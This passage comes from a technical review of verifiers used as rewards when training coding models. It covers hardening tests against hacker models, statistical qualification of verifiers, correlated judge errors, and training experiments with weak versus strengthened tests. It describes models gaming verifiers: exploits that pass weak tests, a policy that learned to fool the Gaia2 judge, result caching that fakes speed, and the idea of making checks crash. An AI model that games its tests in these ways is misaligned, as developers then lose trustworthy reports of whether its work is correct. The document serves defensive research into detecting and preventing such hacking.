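They ran the loop with Gemini 3 Flash on 77 Terminal-Bench tasks and tested the result with a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Its attacks succeeded 39.2% of the time on the original verifiers and 16.7% on the repaired ones. But the share of its honest attempts that passed also fell, from 76.1% to 65.2%. On a task to debug a statistical model, for example, the new tests compared gradients with those of a reference and rejected solutions that had added regularisation, a common way to prevent overfitting.

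A run on KernelBench, the GPU benchmark, shows why the solver is necessary. To save computation, the researchers replaced the solver with the reference solution. Attack success fell to zero, but the final verifier also rejected every honest attempt. The fixer had blocked a standard way of submitting GPU code, and the loop didn't detect this because the reference solution didn't use that method. After another repair, the verifier accepted 98% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's honest attempts and still rejected every attack in the evaluation.

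Some exploits are impossible to block by changing the verifier. One task requires the agent to overwrite a file several times before deleting it. Inside the container, this leaves the same visible state as ordinary deletion, so the verifier can't detect whether the agent skipped the overwrites.

### Hardening against a stronger model

A policy may become more capable during training than the model that tested its verifier. Zeng and colleagues therefore studied whether a weaker model could protect verifiers against stronger models, an approach they call weak-to-strong hardening. They first moved each verifier into a separate environment and copied over only the files needed for grading. They then ran a loop with GPT-5.6 Luna as the hacker and let it read the verifier's code. After each repair, the verifier had to pass a review, accept a collection of known good solutions and let a new solver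 complete the task.

The table shows the results for Claude Opus 5 on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks.

| Verifier | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks without help | Attacks with the verifier's code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 99.3% |
| Separate environment only | 94.4% | 30.1% | 96.1% |
| After the full loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 63.1% |

The separate environment alone accounted for about two-thirds of the improvement against attacks without help. The loop then removed more than half of what was left. Collecting up to 15 attacks and then making a single repair, with the same checks, left the rate at 24.5%, which supports attacking again after each repair. Letting the hacker read the code also helped a good deal, since the final rate was 25.8% without that access.

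The checks on repairs protected honest work. When Zeng and colleagues removed all of these checks, only 71.2% of honest attempts passed. One proposed repair accepted all 11 stored solutions, but the new solver revealed that it would have failed a new solution because it no longer copied a file the solution needed.

When Opus 5 could read the hardened verifier, 63.1% of its attacks still worked, which is a serious limitation. A policy usually can't read the verifier, but it gradually learns from its rewards what the verifier accepts, so the 12.1% may be too optimistic for a long training run. The method also did worse on SETA, a large collection of automatically generated tasks, where 35.1% of Opus 5's unaided attacks still succeeded. The researchers leave tests in actual training to future work.

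### Changing the tests

These loops have to find an exploit before they can block it. Another approach prevents one class of exploits by grading programs on answers they can't have stored. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) uses it in a benchmark of 69 long programming projects. Some projects implement a public standard, and an agent could memorise the expected outputs of the standard's official tests, so the verifiers for these projects also run altered tests with new expected outputs. For the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, for example, they change account balances and limits on computation.

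In projects about speed, the verifiers generate inputs at grading time and use separate inputs to check correctness and to measure speed. An early version repeated its inputs, so a program that stored its earlier results appeared to run 194 times faster, compared with 38 times for the reference solution. The team found this by attacking its own verifiers, and it tested every new check against both the attack and the reference solutions.

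Altered tests catch only some errors. If we change the `dedupe` test [1, 1, 2] to [5, 5, 8], Program C fails because 5 and 8 aren't in its table. Program A still passes because the new list is also in ascending order. To catch a faulty program, an altered test has to change the feature that the program relies on, and we need an oracle to supply the new correct answer.

### When an attack finds nothing

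A single exploit proves that a verifier is faulty, provided someone has shown that the program is wrong. A failed search is much weaker evidence that the verifier is sound, because it shows only that a particular attacker failed with a particular amount of effort. Across the three benchmarks that Zeng and colleagues hardened, Opus 5 could originally cheat on 295 tasks without help. After hardening, it failed in all three attempts on 201 of them. But an attack that works one time in five fails three times in a row 51% of the time, so the same model may still be able to hack some of the 201.

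Rajan provides a clearer example with Terminal-Bench-Science, whose verifiers check scientific results. He gave an agent up to an hour per task to find an exploit, and it found none in the 61 tasks it finished. If every attempt had the same chance of success, this result would still be compatible with a chance of nearly 5%. It is also weak evidence about a policy that makes thousands of attempts and learns from the rewards.

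He then tested the verifiers without a language model, by damaging the reference solutions' outputs in simple ways such as scaling numbers, shuffling rows or replacing values with invalid ones. Of the 40 verifiers, 5 accepted outputs that were wrong by more than the stated precision allowed. One checked only the number of rows and the minimum value in each table, so it gave full reward even when the locations of the minimum weren't numbers. The agent had finished four of these five tasks without finding a way to cheat.

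## Measuring whether a verifier can serve as ground truth

Developers can run a verifier on programs already known to be correct or wrong and count its mistakes, instead of searching for exploits. They need those counts when the verifier disagrees with the official tests, because a verifier that uses more tests or a newer model isn't necessarily right.

### The qualification procedure

Before its verdicts override the official tests, a verifier should meet six conditions.

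1. It accepts the reference solution. If it doesn't, somebody has to find out why. The verifier is usually at fault, but 18 of HumanEval's 164 reference solutions were faulty too.
2. It accepts several correct solutions that work in different ways. For `dedupe`, one could use a dictionary, another a loop with a set, and a third the slow comparison of every element with every element already kept. Copies with renamed variables don't count.
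3. It rejects programs known to be wrong. These should include planted faults and wrong programs that the current policy wrote.
4. It gives the same verdict when run again.
5. Every check finishes. If the checking software crashes or skips a test, that counts as a failure of the check, and never as a pass.
6. Somebody settles its disagreements with the official tests, by running the programs where that can decide the matter and by asking a person where it can't.

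A check can easily meet the wording of the second condition without serving its purpose. Abrich's check did this, because nearly all the AppWorld runs it used made the same change as the reference solution.

For the fourth condition, a few repeated runs catch only very unstable checks. If a verdict flips 5% of the time, three runs still all agree 86% of the time, and it takes 59 runs to see at least one flip with 95% probability.

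The sixth condition separates two kinds of dispute. One is about whether a test distinguishes two programs, which can be settled by running the test on both. The other is about whether the instruction requires the behaviour that the test checks, which somebody has to decide by reading the instruction.

### What happens to repairs without these checks

Rajan shows that a repair can go badly wrong when it relies on a model's opinion instead of execution. He took 11 SWE-bench Verified tasks that his audit had marked for repair and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write tests that would reject the known exploits. In one run he tried 111 of these tests on the reference fix, and 40 passed, 65 failed, 3 stopped with an error and 3 never ran. So 61.9% of the 105 tests that gave a result rejected the reference fix.

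He traced six such failures from another run, and all were plain bugs. One test asserted that Django's `escape` function decodes HTML, although the function encodes it. Another passed the same argument to a function twice.

A model judge also read each test and classified whether it blocked its exploit. Across four versions of the procedure, the judge returned "blocks" 92 times. Rajan ran all of these tests on both the reference fix and the exploit, which settled 61 cases. The judge was right in 31 of them (51%, 95% confidence interval 39% to 63%). In 14 cases the test failed on the reference fix, and in 16 it passed on both programs, so it did not block the exploit.

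Discarding tests that fail on the reference fix raised the judge's score to 26 correct out of 42. All 16 remaining mistakes were tests that also passed on the exploit. Running the reference fix catches tests that are too strict, but a test that is too weak, such as `assert True`, passes on every reference solution and can only be caught by running a wrong program.

The other 31 claims stayed undecided because a test couldn't be inserted, a test crashed, or an exploit no longer applied to the code. In the runs with the reference check, 18 of the 26 undecided claims concerned tests that had crashed or that the check had skipped. The fifth condition matters because the software had passed them on to the judge as if nothing was wrong.

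For whole tasks the result was worse. In the run without the reference check, the judge marked 7 of the 8 hackable tasks as repaired, but execution confirmed only 1. Rajan's average quality score for the tasks rose from 0.57 to 0.82 in that run, slightly more than in the run with the check, so the score did not reveal the problem. Eight tasks are too few for a reliable success rate, but the small sample can't easily explain the gap between the judge's verdicts and the execution results. Gupta and Joshi still list the repair as successful on 9 of 11 tasks, a figure based on the judge's verdicts in the first version of Rajan's paper.

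His own software contained two more faults that produced no error message. Some repair runs read the exploits from a file that a later experiment had overwritten, so 19 of the 20 exploits they targeted were the wrong ones. A command for applying patches also applied only the parts that fit and dropped the rest.

The same approach works much better when execution decides each step. Of 324 patches in SWE-smith's training data that Rajan's model reviews judged wrong, 290 now have a test that passes on the reference fix and fails on the patch. But this only shows that the test works on those two programs. When Rajan ran the new tests for 8 DeepSWE tasks on all 437 accepted patches, they rejected the 12 that his reviews had confirmed as wrong and another 19 that nobody had reviewed. Those 19 might also be wrong, or they might be correct patches that differ harmlessly from the reference.

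### How many programs to test

Suppose a verifier rejects all 60 of the wrong programs that its developers try. If its true false-positive rate is p and the programs are a random sample, the chance of this result is (1 − p)⁶⁰. That chance is 5% when p is about 4.9%, so with 95% confidence the rate could be as high as 4.9%. For n wrong programs and no mistakes, the upper limit is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}$$

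which is roughly 3/n.

| Wrong programs, all rejected | False-positive rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A single mistake among the 60 raises the limit to 7.7%.

Whether a false-positive rate of 4.9% is good enough depends on how often the policy succeeds. If a tenth of its attempts are correct and the verifier accepts all of these, about 31% of the accepted programs are wrong. With a false-positive rate of 1%, about 8% are wrong.

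The formula also requires the programs to be independent, which wrong programs for the same task usually aren't. If a weak test misses one, it may miss the others for the same reason. A standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of programs per task and ρ is the correlation between verdicts on the same task. Gupta and Joshi cite Xin (2026), who found a correlation of 0.53 among an answer checker's failures on eight responses to the same question, although the question's difficulty may explain part of it. At that value, 64 wrong programs from only eight tasks count as about 14 independent ones, and the limit rises from 4.6% to roughly 20%. It is therefore better to test one program from each of many tasks than many programs from a few.

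Another problem with known-wrong programs is that some earlier check had to catch them. Wrong programs that nobody has caught are missing from the sample, and they are probably harder to detect. Developers can avoid this bias by having people closely examine a random sample of the programs that the verifier accepts. If all 60 programs in such a sample are found correct, then at most 4.9% of accepted programs are wrong, with 95% confidence. This result is much stronger than the same limit on the false-positive rate, because it directly bounds what the developer wants to know. However, it depends on the reviewers' accuracy, and they miss errors too.

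### Why both error rates are needed

A verifier that rejects everything would pass any test containing only wrong programs, so developers also need a sample of correct programs. The same formula applies to that sample. If a verifier rejects all 60 wrong programs and accepts all 60 correct ones, each error rate is at most 4.9%, and its Youden index J is at least 0.90. Each limit has a 5% chance of being wrong, so the confidence that both hold is only 90%.

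*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error for tests that coding agents wrote. The benchmark has 619 repository tasks, with an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches per task, all written by coding agents. For each task, an agent reads the issue and writes a test suite that should fail on the old code, pass on the reference fix, accept every correct patch and reject every incorrect one.

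| Agent's model | Suites that separate old code from reference fix | Incorrect patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | J | Suites with no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59.3% | 88.6% | 50.2% | 0.39 | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.1% | 83.7% | 62.2% | 0.46 | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.2% | 85.9% | 66.8% | 0.53 | 7.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 33.1% | 80.2% | 40.6% | 0.21 | 6.0% |

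(J here counts a run without a usable verdict as a mistake.)

The best of the 12 agents wrote a faultless test suite for 9.21% of the tasks. Its tests rejected more incorrect patches than any other agent's, but they also rejected about half of the correct ones. On the DeepSWE tasks, they rejected 96.8% of incorrect patches and accepted only 34.3% of correct ones. A developer who looked only at how many incorrect patches were rejected would have chosen this agent, although Claude Opus 5 had a clearly higher J.

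The most common check on a new test is that it fails on the old code and passes on the reference fix. Sol's suites passed this check on 59.3% of the tasks, over six times the share on which they made no mistakes. The check uses only two programs, and one of them, the old code, contains no attempt at a repair.

The 9.21% is a better result than it looks, because even a suite that judged each patch correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 134 patches right on only about a quarter of the tasks. Lu and colleagues also removed tasks on which a panel of agents consistently succeeded at the reference check, so the benchmark is harder than an ordinary set of tasks. Sol's lead over the two Claude models isn't statistically significant, so the ranking at the top is uncertain.

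A more basic limit is that Lu and colleagues label a patch correct if it passes the official tests. They first excluded tasks whose tests looked weak or too specific, using a model's review and then a manual one. But any wrong patch that still passes is labelled correct, and a suite that correctly rejects it scores lower as a result.

One of their own examples shows this. An issue in the web server Caddy concerns an option that lists several network addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, although the issue doesn't ask for any order. Sol's test ignores the order, so it accepts a patch labelled incorrect. Sol's test also requires an error when the option is empty, which the issue doesn't mention either, so it rejects a patch labelled correct. Both verdicts count as mistakes under the official labels. Only somebody who reads the issue can tell that the first comes from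 an extra requirement in the official tests and the second from one in Sol's test.

The error rates are also useful for choosing training data. Lu and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model to imitate records of agents writing tests. The model wrote faultless suites for 3.23% of the tasks when the records were chosen by how well their tests judged many patches, and for 2.26% when the same amount of data was chosen by the reference check alone. They didn't test whether this difference of six tasks is significant, but the shares of incorrect patches rejected and correct patches accepted were also higher with the first method, by 5 and 6 percentage points.

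### Wrong programs that resemble the policy's

A verifier's error rate depends on the programs used to measure it. Developers can easily plant faults and know the right verdict in advance, but a verifier that catches every planted fault may still miss the mistakes a policy makes.

*Scoring Verifiers* (Ficek, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) is an early attempt to measure verifiers for code. It turns existing programming benchmarks into sets of better and worse solutions for a verifier to score and rank. Rajan cites it for one part of the quality score he uses to select tasks for repair. A reward needs more than correct ranking, because a verifier can put every solution in the right order and still accept wrong ones if its pass mark is too low.

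*ARE* (2025) describes a platform for testing agents in simulated phone apps and evaluates the platform's verifier. The verifier compares the agent's changes with a list of reference actions. Details such as the id of an email must match exactly, and a language model compares free text. The order of actions matters only where one depends on another.

*ARE* tests its verifier by altering reference actions in ways that should or shouldn't change the verdict, then checking that the verifier gives the expected verdict. Under the platform's rules, a run must stay valid if two independent actions are swapped, but become invalid if a reply goes to the wrong email. The harmless alterations are useful because they expose a verifier that rejects anything unfamiliar. But as *ARE* concedes, these tests catch only behaviour that somebody anticipated, and the altered runs may not resemble what an agent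 would do.

The makers also collected 450 runs by agents on Gaia2, a benchmark on the same platform, and people labelled each run. They compared the verifier with a simpler verifier in which the same language model reads all the actions and criteria at once.

| Verifier | Agreement with people | Precision | Correct runs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 72% | 53% | 83% |
| Step-by-step verifier | 98% | 99% | 95% |

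These rounded figures imply that about a third of the runs were correct. That means the language model alone accepted about a third of the roughly 300 wrong runs, while the step-by-step verifier accepted only one or two.

Even this second sample didn't cover everything, because runs by agents that have never trained against a verifier can't include the tricks they would learn in training. When the makers used the verifier in reinforcement learning, a policy learned to fool it, so they added a check on whether the agent's messages made sense. *Gaia2* (2026), the later paper about the benchmark, lists "judge-hacking" among the problems the work uncovered.

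The verifier also assumes that only one set of changes solves each task, so an agent that sends the right message through a different chat app fails. The makers try to word their tasks so that only one solution is right, but when a task still allows another, the false-negative rate depends on how often agents choose it.

Planted faults are still useful because they can reveal weaknesses that no agent has exploited. Rajan's test of scientific graders, mentioned in the previous section, used 780 altered outputs on 40 tasks and found five graders that were too loose. He repaired four so that they rejected every listed alteration and still accepted the reference. The fifth accepts a map of magnetic properties even with all its values multiplied by 1.34. Legitimate methods for this problem tend to underestimate the values, so an expert has to decide how large an error to allow, and more altered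 outputs wouldn't help with that decision.

### Verifiers that share errors

How much a second verifier reduces false positives depends on how independent its errors are from the first's. If each verifier accepts 5% of wrong programs and their errors are independent, both accept only 0.25% of wrong programs. But independence is a strong assumption, and a classic experiment provides evidence against it.

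In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 students independently write a program from the same specification, then ran every version on a million random inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but at least two failed on the same input in 1,255 cases, far more than expected if their errors were independent. Some inputs are harder to handle than others, so programmers working separately still make mistakes on the same ones.

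Language models behave similarly as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how one sentence relates to another, on 1,000 pairs that 100 people had labelled. He recorded which pairs each model got wrong and measured how strongly the errors of any two models were correlated. The average correlation was 0.39. The correction used above for several programs per task also applies to several judges:

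$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\varphi}=\frac{9}{1+8\times0.391}\approx 2.2$$

Nine judges thus carry about as much information as two independent ones. With this correlation, no number of extra judges would get beyond 2.6.

The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single model on 71.8%. A majority vote of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right on about 94%, even allowing for some pairs being harder than others. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, compared with the 0.02% expected from independent judges.

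Choosing models from different companies hardly reduced the correlation between their errors, which averaged 0.39 between model families and about 0.44 within them. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike.

These results may not carry over exactly to code, because the "right" answer was the majority opinion of 100 people, and a minority reading of an ambiguous sentence can be reasonable. But Kohli found almost the same figure, 2.0 votes, on a task where models choose the better of two responses and the right answer is fixed in advance. He notes that the correlation could differ for code review, which he didn't test.

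If it were similar, two verifiers that each accept 5% of wrong programs would both accept about 2.1% of them, roughly eight times as many as if their errors were independent. This is a reason to discount the agreement among Rajan's model reviewers.

Verifiers can also share errors when they rely on the same reference solution, official tests or reading of a vague instruction. Developers should therefore record where each verifier's expected outputs came from, which tests its makers had seen, and who or what judged disputed cases. A check is most useful when it shares none of these with the official tests. A contest site's hidden tests meet this standard fairly well, and so does a property that someone derives from the instruction without looking at the reference solution.

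Developers can also measure how independent two verifiers are by running both on the same programs labelled as wrong and counting how many both accept. That count matters more than either verifier's own error rate.

### How error rates drift

The policy changes during training, so an error rate measured at the start may soon be out of date. For example, if training eliminates the wrong programs that the tests reject, the false-positive rate rises even though the tests stay the same, as an earlier section showed.

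The remaining mistakes can also become harder to spot. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) used 15 language models both to solve problems and to verify solutions without seeing the right answer. When stronger models wrote the solutions, the verifiers rejected a much smaller share of the wrong ones and accepted only a slightly larger share of the correct ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, the share of wrong answers rejected by one verifier fell from 0.68 to 0.17.

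With a true negative rate of 0.17, the verifier accepts 83% of wrong answers. Even if it accepts every correct answer, its Youden's J (the true positive rate minus the false positive rate) is only 0.17, so most of the training signal is lost.

Hard problems cause a different kind of error. In the same study, Gupta and Joshi report that the verifier rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of the problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. An average over all problems hides this difference. If training moves on to harder tasks as the policy improves, the verifier may make more errors of both kinds.

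A stronger judge isn't always much more useful. Zhou and colleagues found that when strong models wrote the solutions, neither GPT-4o nor a 7-billion-parameter model improved the results by much as a judge.

The evidence has clear limits for code because the problems were mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning in ordinary language, and the judges had no tests to run. The comparison was also between different models, none of which was trained against the judges. Gupta and Joshi therefore describe drift in verifiers that have a reference or a test suite as a hypothesis. The effect could be much smaller with a test suite, since a fluent explanation doesn't change the test results. Developers can check this with little effort by drawing a fresh sample of accepted programs at several points in training, examining them and comparing the share that are wrong.

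### What to report

Studies of verifier errors are hard to compare because many don't report which verifier they used, how it was set up, or which programs it judged. Gupta and Joshi propose a list of what each study should report.

| Topic | What to report |
|---|---|
| Verifier | Name, version and settings; which responses it can handle; what unit it judges and any limit on output length; separately, the grader for the final evaluation |
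| Verifier errors | False-positive and false-negative rates, or J with a margin of error, on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training; whether errors are random or systematic; attacks on model-based verifiers; share of invalid responses |
| Training | A trusted reward beside the training reward; the final and the best checkpoint; success with one attempt and with several; variation between runs; no use of entropy (how varied the policy's choices are) as a sign of health |
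| Evaluation | More than one model family; comparison runs with random rewards and with rewards for format only; benchmarks newer than the model and a check for memorised answers; results by problem and category |
| Rewards without a trusted answer | How often the reward is right, as well as how often the generated answer is |
| Data and release | Checked reference answers; training examples filtered by true correctness; published verdicts and code |

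The comparison with random rewards is included because a rise in scores after training doesn't show that the verifier was accurate. One mathematics model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, improved by 21.4 percentage points on a benchmark when its rewards were random, compared with 29.1 points when they were correct. Researchers still disagree about the cause, but one possibility is that the model had memorised test problems.

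For code, the item on verifier errors should require more than J. Gupta and Joshi allow a study to report J in place of the two error rates, but J alone doesn't show how likely an accepted program is to be correct. The verifier in an earlier example had a J of 0.80 but a precision of only 41% when a tenth of the attempts were correct. A verifier that rejects 20% of correct programs and accepts no wrong ones has the same J but a precision of 100%.

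A study of code should also report how many tasks it sampled, which cases nobody could decide, and how it produced its labels. If people examined disputed programs more often than undisputed ones, the study has to weight its results accordingly.

### Reward, audit and ground truth

How accurate a verifier has to be depends on what its verdicts are for.

Training can tolerate a fair number of random errors in the reward, but not a kind of wrong program that always passes and that the policy can find. A verifier with a 10% false-positive rate spread evenly over all wrong programs may therefore be a better reward than one with a 1% rate that always accepts the same trick. The verifier also needs a positive J on each task and enough speed to run thousands of times. Qualifying it for this use should focus on testing it against attacks and on wrong programs from the current policy, and on repeating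 the measurements during training. Stricter tests aren't always better. Sol's suites for DeepSWE catch almost every incorrect patch, but their J is only 0.31 because they reject so many correct ones.

It is hard to decide how to score a program when its check crashes. A reward of zero punishes some correct programs for infrastructure faults. Leaving the program out of the group avoids that, but a policy could then avoid rejection by making the verifier crash. Developers should at least record which programs cause crashes and investigate any increase.

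An **audit** estimates what share of accepted programs are wrong, and no single verdict has to be right. The verifier can be slow and can answer "unknown", but the programs must be a random sample and both error rates must be known for programs of this kind. If the verifier rejects a share r of the accepted programs, the estimated share w that is really wrong is

$$w=\frac{r-\rho^-}{1-\rho^+-\rho^-}$$

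with ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ as the false-positive and false-negative rates. Suppose it rejects 12% of the programs, with error rates of 15% and 5%. Then about 8.8% are wrong. If the false-negative rate is really 10%, the estimate drops to 2.7%. When few programs are wrong, small errors in the false-negative rate change the result a lot, which is one reason why two audits of the same benchmark can disagree so widely.

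A claim of **ground truth** concerns an individual program, and rejecting a program has very different requirements from accepting one. To reject a program that the official tests accept, a verifier needs only one input that the task allows and on which the program reliably does something the instruction rules out. The list [2, 1, 2] is such an input for Program A. Anyone can check the rejection by repeating the run and reading the instruction, so the verifier's average error rate no longer matters. If the instruction leaves the behaviour open, no input can show that the behaviour is wrong, and the official verdict should stand or the task should be reworded.

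Passing more tests can't establish that a program is correct. That requires a proof against a specification that somebody has checked, or a run on every possible input. Without either, a program that passes every test should be labeled "not refuted". Developers can also estimate an upper bound on the share of accepted programs that are wrong. If people examine 299 randomly chosen programs that the verifier accepts and find no errors, then with 95% confidence at most 1% of the programs it accepts are wrong.

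A verifier may also accept a program that the official tests reject. To overrule the tests, somebody has to show that the failed assertion checks for something the instruction doesn't require, as in OpenAI's SymPy example. Even then, the program still has to pass the checks on everything the instruction does require.

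## Training with weak and strengthened rewards

The most direct way to find out whether a stronger verifier produces a better model is to train two copies of a model, changing only the tests that decide the reward, and compare the results. Rajan called for such an experiment after his audits, in which he measured tests but trained no models. Researchers have run versions of it on short functions, contest problems and repository tasks. Stronger tests made almost no difference in one study and a clear difference in another.

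### A preregistered comparison on short functions

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang trained copies of a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 MBPP tasks. Zhang rewarded one copy using the original tests, about 3 per task, and the other using the extra tests in MBPP+, about 105 per task. Both copies had the same tasks, random seeds and compute, and trained for 400 steps of GRPO with eight programs per group. Zhang repeated the comparison with five seeds and preregistered the main analyses, fixing the hypotheses and thresholds before collecting the data.

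The original tests gave 8.37 percentage points more training reward. Zhang then used the extra tests to score both copies on 292 held-out tasks, 128 from MBPP and 164 from HumanEval+. The copy trained with the stronger reward scored only 0.20 points higher (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). Zhang had decided in advance to count a loss of less than 1.5 points as harmless, and the interval's upper limit is about half of that.

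The 1.5-point threshold is generous, though, because training improved results by only 2.3 to 2.9 points on the MBPP tasks and 1.6 to 1.7 on HumanEval+, or about 2 points overall. A loss of 1.5 points would have been most of that gain, and even 0.75 is more than a third of it. The experiment rules out a large absolute loss from the weak tests, but not a sizeable loss relative to what the models learned.

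Zhang also tried to predict which tasks would cause trouble. Before training, the model wrote 16 programs per task, and Zhang calculated what share of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. I call these programs disputed because it isn't yet clear which suite's verdict is correct. This share predicted well where disputed programs later earned rewards (rank correlation 0.80 across 216 tasks, and 0.79 after controlling for difficulty). On the 77 training tasks the audit had flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were disputed, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. The 18 worst test suites accounted for about half of all disputed programs, so a developer with little time could start with those.

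### What the disputed programs say about the stronger tests

Zhang examined all 2,821 disputed programs that the original tests had rewarded, using written, human-approved rules for each task. Of these, 1,342, or 47.57%, were truly wrong (95% interval 36.4% to 60.5%). Most of the others failed because of faults in the extra tests, which rejected correct code, used inputs that the task doesn't allow, or required one convention where the task permits several. Resource limits caused other failures. Under the first version of Zhang's rules, the share of truly wrong programs was 68.84%, and it fell as the review uncovered more faults in the extra tests.

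This means the "strengthened" reward made many mistakes of its own, which matters for the main result. By Zhang's figures, about 59 of every 100 programs passed the original tests. About 9 of those 59 failed the extra tests, and about 4 of the 9 were actually wrong. If every program that failed the original tests was wrong, and every program that passed both suites was correct, then the original tests accepted about 9% of wrong programs and the extra tests rejected up to about 9% of correct ones. Each suite would then have a Youden index J of roughly 0.9.

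By this rough calculation, the second suite was stricter but barely more accurate, which could explain much of the missing benefit. The held-out scores also came from tests of the same kind, so their faults could hide part of a real difference. Zhang's result is therefore weak evidence against repairing tests, but stronger evidence against assuming that more tests make a better reward.

### Did training make the wrong programs more common?

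Disputed programs made up about 15% of rewarded programs throughout training. That share could have grown. In 11.9% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was disputed, so GRPO positively reinforced only disputed programs.

Zhang argues that the weak tests selected for mistakes the model already made and didn't introduce new ones. To check this, Zhang sampled new programs from three untrained models and kept, as before, those that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. For 9 of 11 persistent errors, the typical wrong output was at least as common among these programs as among the trained models' programs that met the same criteria. The models also didn't converge on one trick, as all 55 programs in the largest group of truly wrong programs were different.

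Two other small models gave similar results. For deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct, the rank correlation was 0.81 and the share of truly wrong programs was 45.37%. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the figures were 0.70 and 62.78%, though Zhang reviewed the Llama programs less thoroughly. Runs of 800 steps with these two models also showed no growth, although only the DeepSeek runs were precise enough to detect a modest increase.

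Going by Zhang's counts, each 400-step run produced about 6,400 programs, so the model saw each task only about three times, or about six in an 800-step run. That gives a wrong program little chance to become common in the model's output. The tasks were also short functions, which offer fewer ways to cheat than a repository with files, a history and a test harness.

### Contest problems

He and colleagues compared their HardTestGen tests with the older TACO tests in training. They chose about 5,000 problems that had both kinds of test and trained Qwen3-4B on them with GRPO, once with each set of tests. They evaluated the best checkpoint from the first 100 steps of each run on 105 LiveCodeBench problems.

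| Reward during training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 38.48% | 56.19% |
| TACO tests | 36.95% | 57.14% |
| HardTestGen tests | 39.42% | 64.76% |

With ten attempts, the model trained with the better tests solved eight more problems than the one trained with the TACO tests. With one attempt, the gap was 2.47 points, or fewer than three problems, and the gain over the untrained model was about one problem.

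A second experiment suggests how noisy these scores are. He and colleagues used their tests to sort the model's own solutions to 4,989 problems into correct and wrong, then fine-tuned the same model on them. Its first-attempt score was 36.00% after training on correct solutions, 34.00% after wrong ones and 32.75% after a random mixture. The mixture should have scored between the other two, so differences of a point or two may be chance. The large gap with ten attempts is more convincing, but establishing its size would require repeating the experiment with several seeds and more problems.

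### Repository tasks

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest benefit from stronger tests. It started with 17,861 repository tasks from three public collections. Every task met the usual standard that its tests fail on the old code and pass on the reference fix. An agent based on Qwen3.8-27B wrote plausible wrong patches and ran the tests on them. On 5,351 of the tasks (30%), a wrong patch written from the issue alone earned the full reward.

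Liu, Wang and colleagues strengthened the tests for these tasks to reject the wrong patches. The reference fix still had to pass, and each added check had to follow from the issue or from established public behaviour. They succeeded on 4,909 tasks and used 4,889 of them in the training comparison.

Qwen3.5-4B was trained on these tasks once with the original tests and once with the strengthened ones. Before training, the model solved 47.4% of a 483-problem subset of SWE-bench Verified. After 200 steps with the strengthened tests, it solved 59.1%. With the original tests, it never got above 55.5% in 350 steps.

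On the training tasks, by contrast, the weaker original tests appeared to give better results. By step 250, the model had solved 40.9% of these tasks in all eight attempts under the original tests and 29.0% under the strengthened ones. Liu, Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to wrong patches that the original tests accepted, although some of it could come from correct patches that the strengthened tests reject.

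The weak tests may have done harm in two ways. They rewarded wrong patches, and they could also remove a task before the model had learned to do it, because the training system permanently removes a task once all eight attempts pass. Stronger tests might help less in a training system that keeps every task, since it would avoid the second problem.

The result is also limited because most of the comparisons used a single seed. The strengthened run led at every step that the researchers compared, but repeated measurements of one run aren't independent. The researchers also chose checkpoints using the same benchmark problems they used for evaluation. Every task in the comparison had tests known to accept a wrong patch, so the gain on an ordinary mixture of tasks would probably be smaller.

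A model can still learn from weak tests. In a separate run on 3,606 tasks from R2E-Gym, with all their original tests, the same model improved from 47.4% to 62.0%. The tasks and the length of training were different, so this doesn't show that the original tests were better. It does suggest that the few points gained from repairing tests are small compared with what a good training set-up can achieve.

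### Random errors planted in the verifier

Natural test suites differ in many ways at once, so other researchers isolate the effect of errors by deliberately adding mistakes to a verifier they trust.

Rad and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-3B on Python programming with GRPO for two passes through the data, changing test verdicts at random to produce different values of J. As their theory predicts, accuracy improved when J was positive and got worse when it was negative. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy reached 20.8% with clean verdicts. At a J of 0.3, it reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives. The model still improved in both of these cases, but it learned more slowly, so it was less accurate than the model trained on clean verdicts after the same amount of training.

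In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained the larger Qwen3 8B on MBPP. With up to 20% noise, the average validation reward late in training stayed within 1 point of the run without noise, and with 30% noise, within about 2 points. Plesner and colleagues caution that the confidence intervals allow larger losses and that the results don't establish a general limit. Zhang and Gupta and Joshi cite a tolerance of 15%, apparently from an earlier version of the paper.

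These figures are for noise that reverses all the verdicts in a group together. Gupta and Joshi report that reversing 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points. That is surprising if only J matters, because J is 0.8 with 10% individual noise and 0.7 with 15% group noise.

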